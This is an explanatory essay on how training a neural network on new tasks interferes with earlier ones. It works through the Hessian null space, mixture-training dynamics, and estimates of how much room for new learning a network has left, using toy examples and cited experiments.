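# Learning in the Null Space: How Earlier Tasks Limit and Slow the Learning of New Ones

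## What does it mean for one task to interfere with another?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program gives the network examples, measures how wrong its outputs are (the loss), and changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The network uses the same weights for every task, so a change that improves its performance on one task can affect its performance on another. Interference is the effect of an update made for one task on the loss of another. Researchers mostly use the word for harmful effects and call the effect transfer when the other task improves.

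A task, in this literature, is just a set of examples with a loss of its own. Telling handwritten zeros from ones is a task, and so is adding single digits. The changes to the weights come from the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per weight, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. With w for the whole list of weights and L for the loss, one step is

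w → w − η∇L(w)

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step. In practice the program computes the slopes on a random batch of B examples instead of the whole dataset, which is far cheaper and somewhat inaccurate.

How one task interferes with another depends largely on the training schedule. In mixture training, the network sees examples of all tasks throughout, and each task has its own share of the data. A new task with a share ε of 0.01 supplies one example in a hundred. In sequential training, the network learns one task after another and no longer sees the earlier data. Language models go through both. Pretraining is one large mixture, followed by further stages, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, on what the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes as dramatically different distributions of data.

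### Catastrophic interference

The classic demonstration of harmful interference dates from 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, report that it had 28 input units for the two digits of a sum, 50 hidden units, and 24 output units for the answer. When McCloskey and Cohen drew problems at random from the whole set, the network learned them all. They then trained it on the "ones" (1 + 1, 2 + 1 and so on) until it made no errors, and on the "twos" afterwards. One pass through the twos cut its score on the ones from 100% to 57%, and a second cut it to 30%. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that the score fell to 20% within five passes, 1% after ten and 0% after fifteen. McCloskey and Cohen named this catastrophic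 interference, though it is now more often called catastrophic forgetting.

Hetherington and Seidenberg reproduced the collapse. Their network answered all 16 of its ones problems correctly at first, but only 8.6 on average after one pass through the twos and 2.8 after five. They then retrained it on a mixed set of ones and threes. Three passes raised its score on the ones from 12.5% to 86.3%, and five raised it to 97.5%. The network relearned the ones faster than it learned the unfamiliar threes, so much of the old knowledge was still in the weights. They attributed the collapse mostly to training in rigid blocks. French notes that later work found cases where the loss was more severe.

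### What a step does to another task's loss

Suppose a network has an old task with loss L_old and takes one step on a new task with loss L_new. Write g for the new task's downhill pull, which is minus its gradient. The step displaces the weights by δ = ηg. If the step is short, the change in the old loss is close to the old slopes times the displacement:

ΔL_old ≈ ∇L_old · δ = −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

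The dot stands for the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. It is positive when the lists point roughly the same way, negative when they point against each other, and zero when they are at right angles. A step on the new task therefore lowers the old loss when the gradients agree and raises it when they oppose each other. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, define transfer between two training examples as a positive product and interference as a negative one. The product is the same in either order, so interference between two examples is mutual. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, run the same test between a proposed update and the gradient of each earlier task.

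This definition has a gap where forgetting usually starts, when a network has fully learned the old task. The old loss is then at a minimum, so ∇L_old is zero, and so is its inner product with any other vector. The formula therefore implies that no step on any new task can do harm, yet McCloskey and Cohen's network lost 43 percentage points in one pass.

### A network with two parameters

A toy network shows where the harm comes from. It has two weights, w1 and w2, and computes w1·x1 + w2·x2. The old task consists of one example, the input (1, 1) with target output 1, and its loss is half the squared error, ½(w1 + w2 − 1)², so the old task requires only that w1 + w2 = 1. Training has left the weights at (0.5, 0.5), where the old loss is zero. Here is the old loss after various moves from that point.

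| Change in (w1, w2) | New weights | Sum | Old task's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 1.0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.7) | 1.4 | 0.08 |
| (0.5, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.125 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |

Moving any distance along (1, −1) leaves the old task's loss unchanged, because one weight increases by as much as the other decreases. This direction makes up the old task's null space, the directions of change that leave the earlier tasks' outputs, and so their loss, unchanged. Moving along (1, 1) raises the loss immediately. This is a protected direction, one in which a change raises the earlier tasks' loss, so that further training on those tasks tends to undo the change. Any other move combines the two. For example, the change (0.5, 0) is the sum of (0.25, −0.25), which doesn't affect the loss, and (0.25, 0.25), which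 accounts for the whole increase of 0.125.

The cost along (1, 1) also quadruples when the distance doubles. This is the signature of a second-order effect, and the next term of the Taylor expansion (the standard approximation of a function by its slope, its curvature and so on) captures it:

ΔL_old ≈ ∇L_old · δ + ½δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian of the old loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which gives the curvature in every direction. In the toy network all four entries of H equal 1, so ½δᵀHδ equals ½(δ1 + δ2)², which matches every row of the table. At the minimum the slope is zero, so only the curvature term remains.

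A new task with input (1, 0) and target 1 requires w1 = 1. At (0.5, 0.5), its negative gradient g is (0.5, 0). The old task's gradient is zero there, so by the first-order test the two tasks do not interfere. One step with η = 0.1 moves the weights to (0.55, 0.5), where the old gradient is Hδ = (0.05, 0.05) and the new task's gradient is (−0.45, 0). Their inner product is now negative, because the old loss is curved and its gradient begins to oppose the new task as soon as the weights leave the minimum. The first step of sequential training therefore raises the old task's loss only slightly, and later steps raise it by increasing amounts. While g stays about the same, ten steps raise the old loss roughly a hundred times as much as one.

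Sequential training on the new task alone ends at weights (1, 0.5), which solve the new task perfectly but make the old input give 1.5 instead of 1. The network forgot because it saw no old examples that would correct the sum, even though the weights (1, 0) solve both tasks and are no harder to represent. Mixture training would include those examples and end at (1, 0).

The same idea applies to each layer of a real network. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, point out that if a change ΔW satisfies ΔW·x = 0 for the old task's inputs, the layer's output for those inputs stays the same. If this holds in every layer, the later layers also receive the same inputs as before, so the old task's outputs are exactly preserved. In the toy network, this condition means that the change must be at right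 angles to the input (1, 1).

### Does the curvature account hold in trained networks?

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, use the same expansion to derive an upper limit on forgetting of ½λ‖δ‖², where λ is the curvature in the steepest direction and ‖δ‖ is the distance the weights travel. They tested the idea on Permuted MNIST, in which each task is to recognise handwritten digits after a different fixed shuffling of the pixels. Networks trained throughout with settings that favour wide, gently curved minima forgot about a twelfth as much as networks trained without them. Using those settings only on the old task helped more than using them only on the new one. The test doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because the settings (dropout, the learning rate, the batch size) also change how far the weights move.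 *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the expansion to models tuned on one task after another, and suggests that it may explain why tuning on safety tasks first can lead to more forgetting than tuning on capability tasks first.

Kwapong (2026) measured this more directly in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, training small networks on pairs of image-sorting tasks and computing the slope and curvature terms separately 20 steps into the second task. Where the network had learned the first task to about 97% accuracy or better, curvature made up between 65% and 90% of the estimated damage. In the setups where forgetting was slow, the curvature term also predicted which runs would eventually forget more (correlations of 0.71 to 0.87), while the slope term did not. But a network that never got beyond 78% on its tasks still had a gradient on the old task nearly as large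 as on the new one in the slow setup, and the slope term made up 57% of the estimated damage there. The claim that the harm is second-order therefore applies to well-learned tasks, and a half-learned task can be harmed at first order.

The expansion is also local. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that it can be arbitrarily bad for large weight changes, but argue that losses near the minima of large networks behave well enough for it to be useful. French uses the term "weight cliffs" for places where a small weight change destroys earlier learning. In one of Kwapong's fast-forgetting runs, accuracy on the old task fell from 99% to about 16% within tens of steps, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two choices. In such cases the weights soon leave the region where the curvature measured at the old minimum describes the loss.

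### Noise and room

Suppose the old task in the toy example has two examples, both with input (1, 1), one with target 0.9 and the other with 1.1. The best sum is still 1, and the gradient over both examples is zero there. But the gradient on a batch with only one of them is not zero, and with η = 0.1 the step shifts each weight by 0.01, up or down depending on which example was drawn. Gradient noise is this random difference between the gradient of a sampled batch and the gradient over all the data. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√B as the batch size B grows. The old task's noise here lies entirely along (1, 1), the protected direction, because each example's gradient is a multiple of its input. Something similar seems to hold in larger networks. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite work in which the largest eigenvalues of the gradients' covariance (how strongly they scatter in their main directions)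 come close to those of the Hessian, so steep curvature and strong noise tend to go together.

Spare capacity is what a network can still learn without getting worse at what it already does. With only the old task in place, the toy network has one free direction out of two, and learning w1 = 1 by moving the weights to (1, 0) uses it up. A third task that required w2 = 0.3 would have to damage one of the others. A new task that required w1 + w2 = 2 would contradict the old one however many free directions the network had elsewhere. Training on a mixture of tasks doesn't remove the competition for capacity. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) find in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that in small models, the updates from frequent tasks undo what a rare task's last batch contributed before that task's next batch arrives.

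This difficulty is called the stability–plasticity trade-off, or dilemma, which Riemer and colleagues trace to Carpenter and Grossberg (1987). A network needs stability to keep what it has learned and plasticity to learn something new, and the same weights must provide both. McCloskey and Cohen's adder learned new material easily but had almost no stability. Other networks have the opposite problem, because their earlier learning leaves them slow to learn later tasks or unable to learn them. For a network that has to keep its earlier abilities, the trade-off comes down to which weight changes can still be used for new learning and how long learning takes when it is limited to those changes.

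## Why do only null-space changes last while earlier tasks are still trained?

Mixture training keeps including old examples, so it partly undoes changes in the protected directions but leaves changes in the null space intact. A calculation on a quadratic loss shows how much of a change survives in each direction and how quickly it reaches that level. The calculation omits gradient noise, which slows learning further.

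### A push against a spring

Take a network that has fully learned its old tasks, and add a new task with a share ε of the data. Let δ be the displacement from the old solution. Close to that solution the old tasks' loss rises by ½δᵀHδ, and the new task's loss falls by about g·δ. Weighting each by its share of the data gives the training loss, up to a constant:

(1−ε)·½δᵀHδ − ε g·δ

One step of gradient descent then changes the displacement like this:

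δ → δ − η(1−ε)Hδ + ηεg

The last term is the push from the new task, which is the same at every step, and the middle term is the resistance from the old tasks, which grows in proportion to the displacement.

H mixes the weights together, but every Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the mixing disappears. A displacement along an eigenvector meets resistance along that same eigenvector, in proportion to the curvature h there. The calculation therefore splits into a separate equation for each direction. With a for the displacement along one eigenvector, and g from here on for the part of the pull along it,

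a → (1 − η(1−ε)h)·a + ηεg

Each step takes away a fixed fraction of the displacement built up so far and adds a fixed amount. A spring under a constant weight does much the same: it stretches until the tension equals the weight. Here the displacement stops growing at

a* = εg / ((1−ε)h)

The remaining gap to a* shrinks to 37% of its size about every 1/(η(1−ε)h) steps. Where h = 0, there is no restoring force, so the displacement is ηεg·t after t steps and grows without limit.

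If ε = 0.01, η = 0.1 and g = 1, the new task adds 0.001 to the displacement at every step, whatever the curvature. These additions total 1 after 1,000 steps and 10 after 10,000.

| Curvature h | Displacement stops at | Time constant (steps) | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0101 | 10 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 101 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1,010 | 0.63 | 1.01 |
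| 0.001 | 10.1 | 10,101 | 0.95 | 6.35 |
| 0 | no limit | none | 1 | 10 |

In a direction with h = 1, the displacement comes within 1% of its limit after about 45 steps and barely changes after that. By step 1,000, the old tasks have undone 99% of the new task's pushes in that direction, compared with 37% where h = 0.01 and 5% where h = 0.001. The reversal is partial, so even a steep direction keeps a small displacement for as long as the new task's push continues.

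The limit a* does not depend on the learning rate η. A higher learning rate brings the weights to this limit sooner, but neither it nor a longer run moves them past it in a protected direction. The limit does depend on the new task's share of the data. If that share were a half instead of a hundredth, the limit for h = 1 would be 1, about a hundred times higher. A rare task therefore relies on the null space far more than a common one does.

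### How flat is flat enough?

Strictly, the null space contains only directions of zero curvature, but which directions act as null in practice depends on the new task's share, its pull and the time available. After 1,000 steps, the row with h = 0.001 is hard to tell from the row with h = 0, and its limit of 10.1 may lie well beyond anything the new task needs. If the task needs a displacement d, a direction is effectively free when h is well below εg/((1−ε)d). With T steps left, any direction with h well below 1/(η(1−ε)T) also behaves as flat, because the resistance has no time to build up.

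Changes in nearly flat directions still raise the old tasks' loss, though. At the stopping point the rise is ½ha*², which equals ε²g²/(2(1−ε)²h) and so gets larger as the curvature gets smaller. For h = 1, the old tasks' loss rises by 0.00005 and the new task gains 0.0101. For h = 0.001, the rise is 0.051 and the gain is 10.1. When each is weighted by its share of the data, the rise in the old tasks' loss is always exactly half the new task's gain. Mixture training limits forgetting by balancing it against new learning, so it allows quite a lot of forgetting where the old tasks' curvature is low.

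In matrix form, the stopping point is δ* = (ε/(1−ε))·H⁻¹g. Statisticians have long used the same form in influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for more or less. The predicted change is the inverse Hessian times the example's downhill pull, scaled by the change in its weight. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that this assumes training has reached a unique optimum. A null space breaks that assumption, since zero curvature has no inverse. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) gives a form for K steps of training, (I − exp(−ηKG))G⁻¹g, where G is the curvature. In steep directions the exponential vanishes and leaves G⁻¹g, the stopping point. In flat directions the expression tends to ηKg, the steady growth in the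 table's last row.

### When the new task's pull fades

A constant pull is the least realistic assumption here, because a task's gradient shrinks as the network learns it. Suppose that the new task has a curvature k of its own along the same direction, so that its pull is g − ka and it needs a displacement of g/k. The forces now balance at

a* = εg / ((1−ε)h + εk)

As a fraction of the displacement the new task needs, this is 1/(1 + (1−ε)h/(εk)). With ε = 0.01 and k = 1, the fraction is 1% where h = 1, 50% where h = 0.01, 91% where h = 0.001, and 100% where h = 0. It is one half where the old curvature h is about ε times the new curvature k.

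Many tasks have more than one solution, so a new task can be learned with a lasting change only in the null space, as the two-weight network from earlier shows. Its old task requires w1 + w2 = 1, its new task requires w1 = 1, and the weights start at (0.5, 0.5). The new task's pull, (0.5, 0), has components of length 0.354 along both the protected direction (1, 1) and the null direction (1, −1). With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the displacement along (1, 1), where the curvature is 2, levels off near 0.0018 within about 20 steps. The weights keep moving slowly along (1, −1), and the error in w1 shrinks with a time constant of about 2,000 steps. As the error shrinks, so does the push that held the weights off the old solution, and the 0.0018 displacement decays to zero. Training ends at (1, 0), which differs from the starting point only along the null direction.

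The new task's error falls with a time constant of 10 steps when the task is trained alone and 2,000 steps in the mixture, which is 200 times slower. A factor of 100 arises because the task makes up only 1% of the data, and a factor of 2 because only half of the pull's squared length lies in the null direction. This slowdown occurs even without noise.

### Where the calculation stops holding

The calculation assumes steps small enough that η(1−ε)h stays below 2. Above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the error it corrects, so the displacement grows instead of settling. The calculation also assumes plain gradient descent, while most large networks train with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, or with Adam, which also rescales the step for each weight. Without noise, neither momentum nor Adam changes where the forces balance, but both change how fast the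 weights get there.

The quadratic form is the more serious limit, because the loss may be flat along a direction at the old solution but rise further out. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, encountered this problem when trying to move trained networks as far as possible without changing their outputs. Their method takes a small step in the null space, then a few gradient steps to restore the original outputs, and recomputes the Hessian whenever the drift exceeds a threshold. They applied it to networks of 64 units that hold three binary memories. When the walks followed random null directions, a continuous set of states replaced the eight stable internal states that had stored the memories, while the task loss stayed below 0.01.

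So the null space can extend a long way, but it curves, and the network needs a restoring force to follow it. In mixture training, the old examples supply that force. The method and mixture training also share a formula. When the method steers towards a chosen goal, it scales the goal's gradient along each eigenvector by 1/(1 + h/μ), which is the fraction derived above with μ = εk/(1−ε). Users of the method choose μ by hand, between a ten-millionth and a thousandth of the largest curvature, whereas in mixture training the new task's share and curvature determine it.

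### Does learning happen in the steep directions or the flat ones?

One well-known result seems to contradict this. In a classification task with k classes, the Hessian typically has about k large eigenvalues and many small ones. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found that, soon after training begins, nearly all of the gradient lies in the space of the top k eigenvectors, the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. For one network that classified handwritten digits, this space had 10 dimensions out of roughly 90,000. They also found that it barely moved after the first hundred steps or so.

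This led them to suggest that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace. The first-order change in the loss is −η‖∇L‖², so if nearly all of the gradient lies in the top space, a step confined to that space should lower the loss nearly as much as a full step. If they were right, learning would happen in the directions that most resist change.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the inference directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained three small networks with a batch size of 50: a fully connected network on 5,000 handwritten digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 small photographs, and a two-layer transformer on 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment. Once at least 95% of the gradient's length lay in the top space (on a running average), they split the run into three copies. The first continued as before, the second kept only the part of each update inside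 the top space, and the third kept only the part outside it, which they call the bulk. They recomputed the top space at every step.

The copy confined to the top space stopped improving, and its loss slowly rose over the long run. The copy confined to the bulk learned as well as ordinary training, although it discarded most of every update. The networks still had room to improve at the split, when training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer. The distances the weights moved also fit the spring picture. In the top-space copy, the weights moved a short way from the split and stayed there, while the weights in the other two copies kept moving and covered similar distances.

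Their explanation uses a loss with two weights, ½(1000x² + y²). At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5 the gradient is (10, 0.5), so about 99.9% of its length lies along x. But y accounts for 0.125 of the total loss of 0.175 and is fifty times as far from the minimum. The gradient is large along x only because the curvature multiplies a tiny displacement by 1,000. Gradient noise keeps producing such displacements, and the next steps correct them. When Song and colleagues switched to gradients over the whole dataset, the alignment with the top space vanished almost at once, while the loss continued smoothly. Gur-Ari and colleagues had measured the gradient correctly, but its size in a direction is a poor guide to how far the weights will move in that direction.

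Song and colleagues got the same result with larger learning rates, with momentum and with Adam. They measured how far the transformer's weights moved per unit of gradient over the first 1,000 steps of full-batch training. Gradient descent with momentum moved them about 0.007 in the top space and 0.083 in the bulk, compared with a nominal rate of 0.01 in both. Adam with momentum moved them 0.0004 in the top space and 2.66 in the bulk. These optimizers speed up training largely by moving the weights faster along the flat directions.

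*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same split when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average them. In *BSFA* (2025), changing only the size of the bulk updates markedly affected training speed. But the steep part of the update is still useful. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) trained networks with only bulk updates from the start. They often matched or beat ordinary training, but at larger learning rates the loss frequently diverged early. The spring picture roughly predicts this, since a network without the steep part of the update loses the force that brings it back when the null space bends. For a quadratic loss, *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives the step sizes at which steep-direction updates lower the loss on average, so even in this case, whether these updates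 help depends on the step size.

These experiments support the mechanism only in part. Song and colleagues trained each network on a single task, so their Hessian is that of the whole training loss, not of the loss on earlier tasks. Their bulk also only roughly approximates the null space, because it includes every direction outside the top 10 (or the top 2, for the transformer), some of which have moderate curvature. The evidence shows that the directions of highest curvature cannot sustain learning, but not that learning needs directions of exactly zero curvature, and the table above suggests that it doesn't.

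Schlegel (2026), in *Does Catastrophic Forgetting Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran a version with a sequence of tasks that shows why the choice of Hessian matters. A small network learned ten differently shuffled versions of the handwritten digits, and the projections used the steep directions of the current task.

| Updates allowed | Average accuracy at the end | Average fall from each task's peak |
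|---|---|---|
| All | 64.1% | 31.3 points |
| Bulk only | 62.1% | 33.5 points |
| Top 10 directions only | 45.7% | 8.0 points |

Keeping updates out of the new task's steep directions did nothing to protect the old tasks. The top space rotated sharply at every change of task, so the directions that mattered to the old digits lay mostly in the new task's bulk, where training could still move the weights. The network confined to the top space forgot less, but it learned much less. Schlegel reads the results as a sign that forgetting, like learning, happens in the bulk. That is right if "bulk" means the current task's bulk, but the old tasks are still harmed by movement in the directions that matter to them.

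### The same balance without old examples

When the old data are gone, the new task's push and the old tasks' resistance still trade places, but nothing makes the weights stop. de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, work this out for a network that has learned a task A and now trains only on a task B. Apart from the learning rate, the sum of the two losses changes at the rate

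−‖∇L_B‖² − ∇L_A·∇L_B

Near A's solution, ∇L_A is approximately F_A·δ, where δ is the change in the weights from that solution and F_A is A's Fisher information matrix, which equals the Hessian at a minimum for the usual losses. At first B's gradient is large and A's is small, so the combined loss falls quickly. As the network learns B, B's gradient shrinks and A's grows until they cancel. Past that point, any further reduction in B's loss would raise A's loss by more.

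The two-weight network goes through all of this in a few dozen steps. When it trains on the new task alone, the combined loss starts at 0.125, all from the new task. After about seven steps, w1 reaches 0.75, the two terms cancel, and the combined loss is 0.0625. The loss then climbs back to 0.125, now all from the old task. Mixture training avoids this climb because its updates include the old task's resistance.

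De Haan and colleagues saw the same fall and rise in a small network that learned some of the handwritten digits first, then the rest, and had to tell all of them apart. It happened even when they used the full Fisher matrix to penalize moving the weights that mattered to task A. This is a little surprising, because for quadratic losses such a penalty has the same balance point as mixture training. A penalty of strength β matches a new-task share of 1/(1+β), so β = 99 corresponds to a mixture with 1% new-task data. They give two reasons the penalty fails. The stored curvature becomes outdated as the weights move away from A's solution. Each example of a new digit also pushes down the outputs for the old digits by an amount that varies between examples, and a penalty that depends only on the weights cannot cancel this variation. Training on real old examples avoids both problems, because their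 gradients are computed at the current weights.

Their own method builds the resistance into the network's activity. Each neuron receives a learning signal for the new task and a preservation signal for the old one, and the weights change only after the activity settles. They derive that the resulting update is roughly the new task's gradient multiplied by the inverse of the old task's curvature, −ηF_A⁻¹∇L_B. This has the same form as a*, but their method applies it in a single update, while mixture training reaches it through many pushes and reversals. Their upper limit on the method's forgetting looks too low, because it uses the inverse of the largest curvature, whereas an update of this form does the most damage where the curvature is small but not zero, as in the row with h = 0.001.

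They then tested the method on five pairs of digits learned in sequence, with all ten digits to tell apart at the end:

| Training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| New task only | 19.3% |
| Penalty on moving important weights | 19.8% |
| De Haan and colleagues' method | 51.4% |
| New task plus 200 stored old examples | 71.1% |
| All tasks together | 98.2% |

The last row is mixture training. The methods ranked in the same order on small photographs, where the stored-curvature method scored 50.2%, training with stored examples scored 62.3%, and training on all tasks together scored 92.2%. Using stored curvature to preserve old abilities recovers part of what sequential training loses, but just 200 real examples recovered more on both benchmarks.

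## How much room is left, and can a new task use more than that?

In the two-weight network, the old task imposes one condition on two weights, which leaves one free direction. Subtracting the number of conditions from the number of weights works for a layer of any size, and it gives a first estimate of how much a network can still learn without disturbing its earlier tasks.

### Counting free directions in one layer

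A layer that multiplies an input of n numbers by a weight matrix W with m rows has m·n weights. If the earlier tasks' inputs to this layer span r of the n dimensions, each input is a weighted sum of the same r vectors. The earlier condition for an unchanged output, ΔW·x = 0, has to hold for each of these vectors. This puts r conditions on each row of ΔW, which leaves n − r free directions per row and m(n − r) in the whole layer. The free share is (n − r)/n for any m.

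With n = 512 and r = 400, 112 of every 512 directions are free, or about 22%. If the layer also has 512 rows, 57,344 of its 262,144 directions are free.

The number of free weight directions can be larger than this. The condition ΔW·x = 0 keeps the layer's own output fixed, but preserving the earlier tasks only requires the network's final output to stay the same. If the layers above respond to only s of the m output directions, a linear network has r·s protected weight directions in this layer instead of r·m. With r = 400 and s = 300, that leaves 142,144 free directions, or 54%.

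Changes in different layers can also cancel. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w1 and then by w2, and an old task requires w1·w2 = 1. At w1 = w2 = 1, changing either weight alone raises the loss, so counting free directions layer by layer gives zero. But raising w1 a little and lowering w2 by the same amount leaves the product almost unchanged, so the network as a whole has one free direction.

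For a whole network, each output number that has to stay fixed on an old example adds at most one protected direction. In one null-space walk, Huang and colleagues kept 1,000 outputs fixed on 512 images in a classifier with 22 million weights. That protects at most 512,000 directions, or 2.3% of the total. But ImageNet, the classifier's training set, has more than a million images, and keeping the outputs fixed on all of them would impose more than a billion conditions, far more than the number of weights.

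### Why small singular values stand in for zeros

On real data, the exact count of free dimensions is usually zero. In a layer with 512 inputs, r reaches 512 once the old data include 512 linearly independent input vectors, and a little noise in each input is enough to make them independent.

A singular value decomposition of the old inputs gives a finer measure. It finds n perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value σ, where σ² is the sum of the squared components of all old inputs along that direction. If one row of W changes by a length a along the direction, the squared changes in the old outputs add up to σ²a². For a single layer with a squared-error loss, σ² is the curvature h from the spring calculation, summed over the examples. When there is no null space left, a new task can use directions with a small σ with little harm to the old tasks. Methods that project updates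 into the null space therefore need a cutoff below which σ counts as zero.

Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks*, set the cutoff so that the directions counted as used hold 95% of the energy (the sum of squares) of the old inputs. The first layer of their image network reads patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. Four of those 27 dimensions were enough to reach the cutoff for the old patches, so by this measure the other 23, or 85%, are nearly free.

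The amount of room left can depend heavily on the eigenvalue cutoff. Huang and colleagues computed every eigenvalue of the Hessian for their small memory networks, which have 4,611 weights each. The eigenvalues fall smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap where a cutoff would naturally go.

| Cutoff, relative to the largest curvature | Directions below it | Share of all directions |
|---|---|---|
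| 10⁻⁷ | 1,701 | 36.9% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,684 | 79.9% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4,145 | 89.9% |
| 10⁻³ | 4,418 | 95.8% |
| 10⁻² | 4,565 | 99.0% |

Mixture training also has a curvature cutoff, which the spring calculation puts at εg/((1−ε)d), where ε is the task's share of the data. If the pull g and the needed displacement d are both 1, the cutoff is 0.11 for a task with a tenth of the data and 0.001 for a task with a thousandth. The largest curvature in these networks was about 10.8, so about 99% of the directions lie below the first cutoff and 90% below the second.

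Free directions help a new task only if its inputs lie partly along them. A weight change that preserves the outputs for old inputs affects a new input only through the part of it outside the old inputs' span. Bindra and Panwar measured that part in a network trained on five classes of small photographs. For photographs of unseen classes, between 5% and 15% of the energy (squared length), depending on the layer, lay outside the space that held 95% of the old activity. For new photographs of the old classes, it was between 5% and 14%. In the upper layers, where about 6% of the energy lay outside, the outside part was about a quarter as long as the whole activity. A weight change using only that part would have to be about four times as long as one using the whole activity for the same effect.

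### When the old tasks fill the network

Bindra and Panwar also derive the least harm a new task can do to earlier ones once no room is left, for a network whose last layers are linear. Let b be the number of units in the narrowest of these layers. Every output passes through these units, so the old and new outputs together span at most b dimensions. The new output takes up one dimension, leaving at most b − 1 for the parts of the old outputs that point in other directions.

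The least damaging choice is to keep the b − 1 strongest modes of those old outputs and give up the rest, by a theorem on approximating matrices that Eckart and Young published in 1936. Let σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ … be the singular values of the old outputs after their component along the new output has been removed. The interference I, here the summed squared change in the old outputs, then satisfies

I ≥ the sum of σ_i² over all i ≥ b

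Suppose b = 2, and the network has two perpendicular old outputs, 3 and 2 units long. A new example requires an output perpendicular to both. At best, the network keeps the longer old output and loses the shorter one, so I is at least 2² = 4. In a numerical test with b = 4, training all layers with Adam ended at exactly the lower bound, 1.7995, in all six runs.

The bound is not always reachable. Suppose the new example reuses the input of the 3-unit example but requires a perpendicular output 1 unit long. Changing the output for that input alone uses 3² + 1² = 10.

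The bound can also fail when the upper layers are not linear. ReLU, a common nonlinearity, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Bindra and Panwar found that with a ReLU layer above the bottleneck, interference fell to 0.0000, below the linear bound of 2.886.

A bottleneck of a single unit shows why. Suppose the old example sets this unit to 1 and requires the output (1, 0), while a new example requires (0, 1). If everything above the unit is linear, all outputs are multiples of one vector, and the bound is 1. If the unit instead feeds two ReLU units, one receiving its value and the other its negative, the old example still gives exactly (1, 0), and a new example that sets the bottleneck unit to −1 gives (0, 1).

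The two examples activate different ReLU units, so they pass through different linear functions. The bound still holds in a ReLU network if the new example and all the old ones activate the same units above the bottleneck. The counterexample is one small construction, so it proves that a nonlinear network can exceed the linear limit but doesn't show how often large networks do.

### How many tasks fit?

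*Effect of Spherical Parameter Space on Number of Non-Forgetting Tasks* (Mirhosseini, 2026) counts tasks instead of directions. In its model, all possible weight settings lie on a sphere with very many dimensions. Each task has one best point on the sphere, and every point within an angle ρ of it is acceptable. If the loss has curvature λ in every direction and may rise by at most τ per dimension, then ρ = √(2τ/λ).

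In very many dimensions, randomly chosen directions are almost perpendicular. The point that lies equally close to T perpendicular directions is their rescaled sum, and the cosine of its angle to each of them is 1/√T. This one point satisfies all T tasks if the angle is smaller than ρ, which means

T < 1/cos²ρ

An angle of 60° allows 3 tasks, 80° allows 33 and 85° allows 131. The angle shrinks as curvature grows, so a fourfold increase in the sharpest task's curvature reduces an 80° angle to 40°, which leaves room for one task. Mirhosseini also clusters related tasks and replaces ρ with ρ − φ, where φ is the typical angle between a task's best point and the centre of its cluster.

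Below this limit, a shared solution almost certainly exists when the number of dimensions is very large. The theorem doesn't rule out shared solutions above the limit, and it doesn't establish that training would find one below it. Assuming equal curvature removes the null space, since every direction is protected, so all the room in this model comes from the loss that each task tolerates. Trained networks have many nearly flat directions, so the model is pessimistic, and Mirhosseini describes it as a worst case.

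### Room that shrinks by a constant fraction

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how room shrinks as a language model learns one set of facts after another. The models are compressed to 4 bits, so each weight is stored as one of 16 codes, with a scale shared by a block of weights. All unrounded values within a certain interval, called the cell, round to the same code. The method trains the model on new facts while keeping every weight inside its cell, so rounding the weights again gives back the released file exactly. Room is how far the weights can still move within their cells.

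This room differs from the null space because a change that stays inside the cells can still damage what the model does, even though the original file is guaranteed to be recoverable. After five more updates, the model kept 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set of facts. It kept 84.8% when Liu and colleagues replayed samples of the earlier sets during each update.

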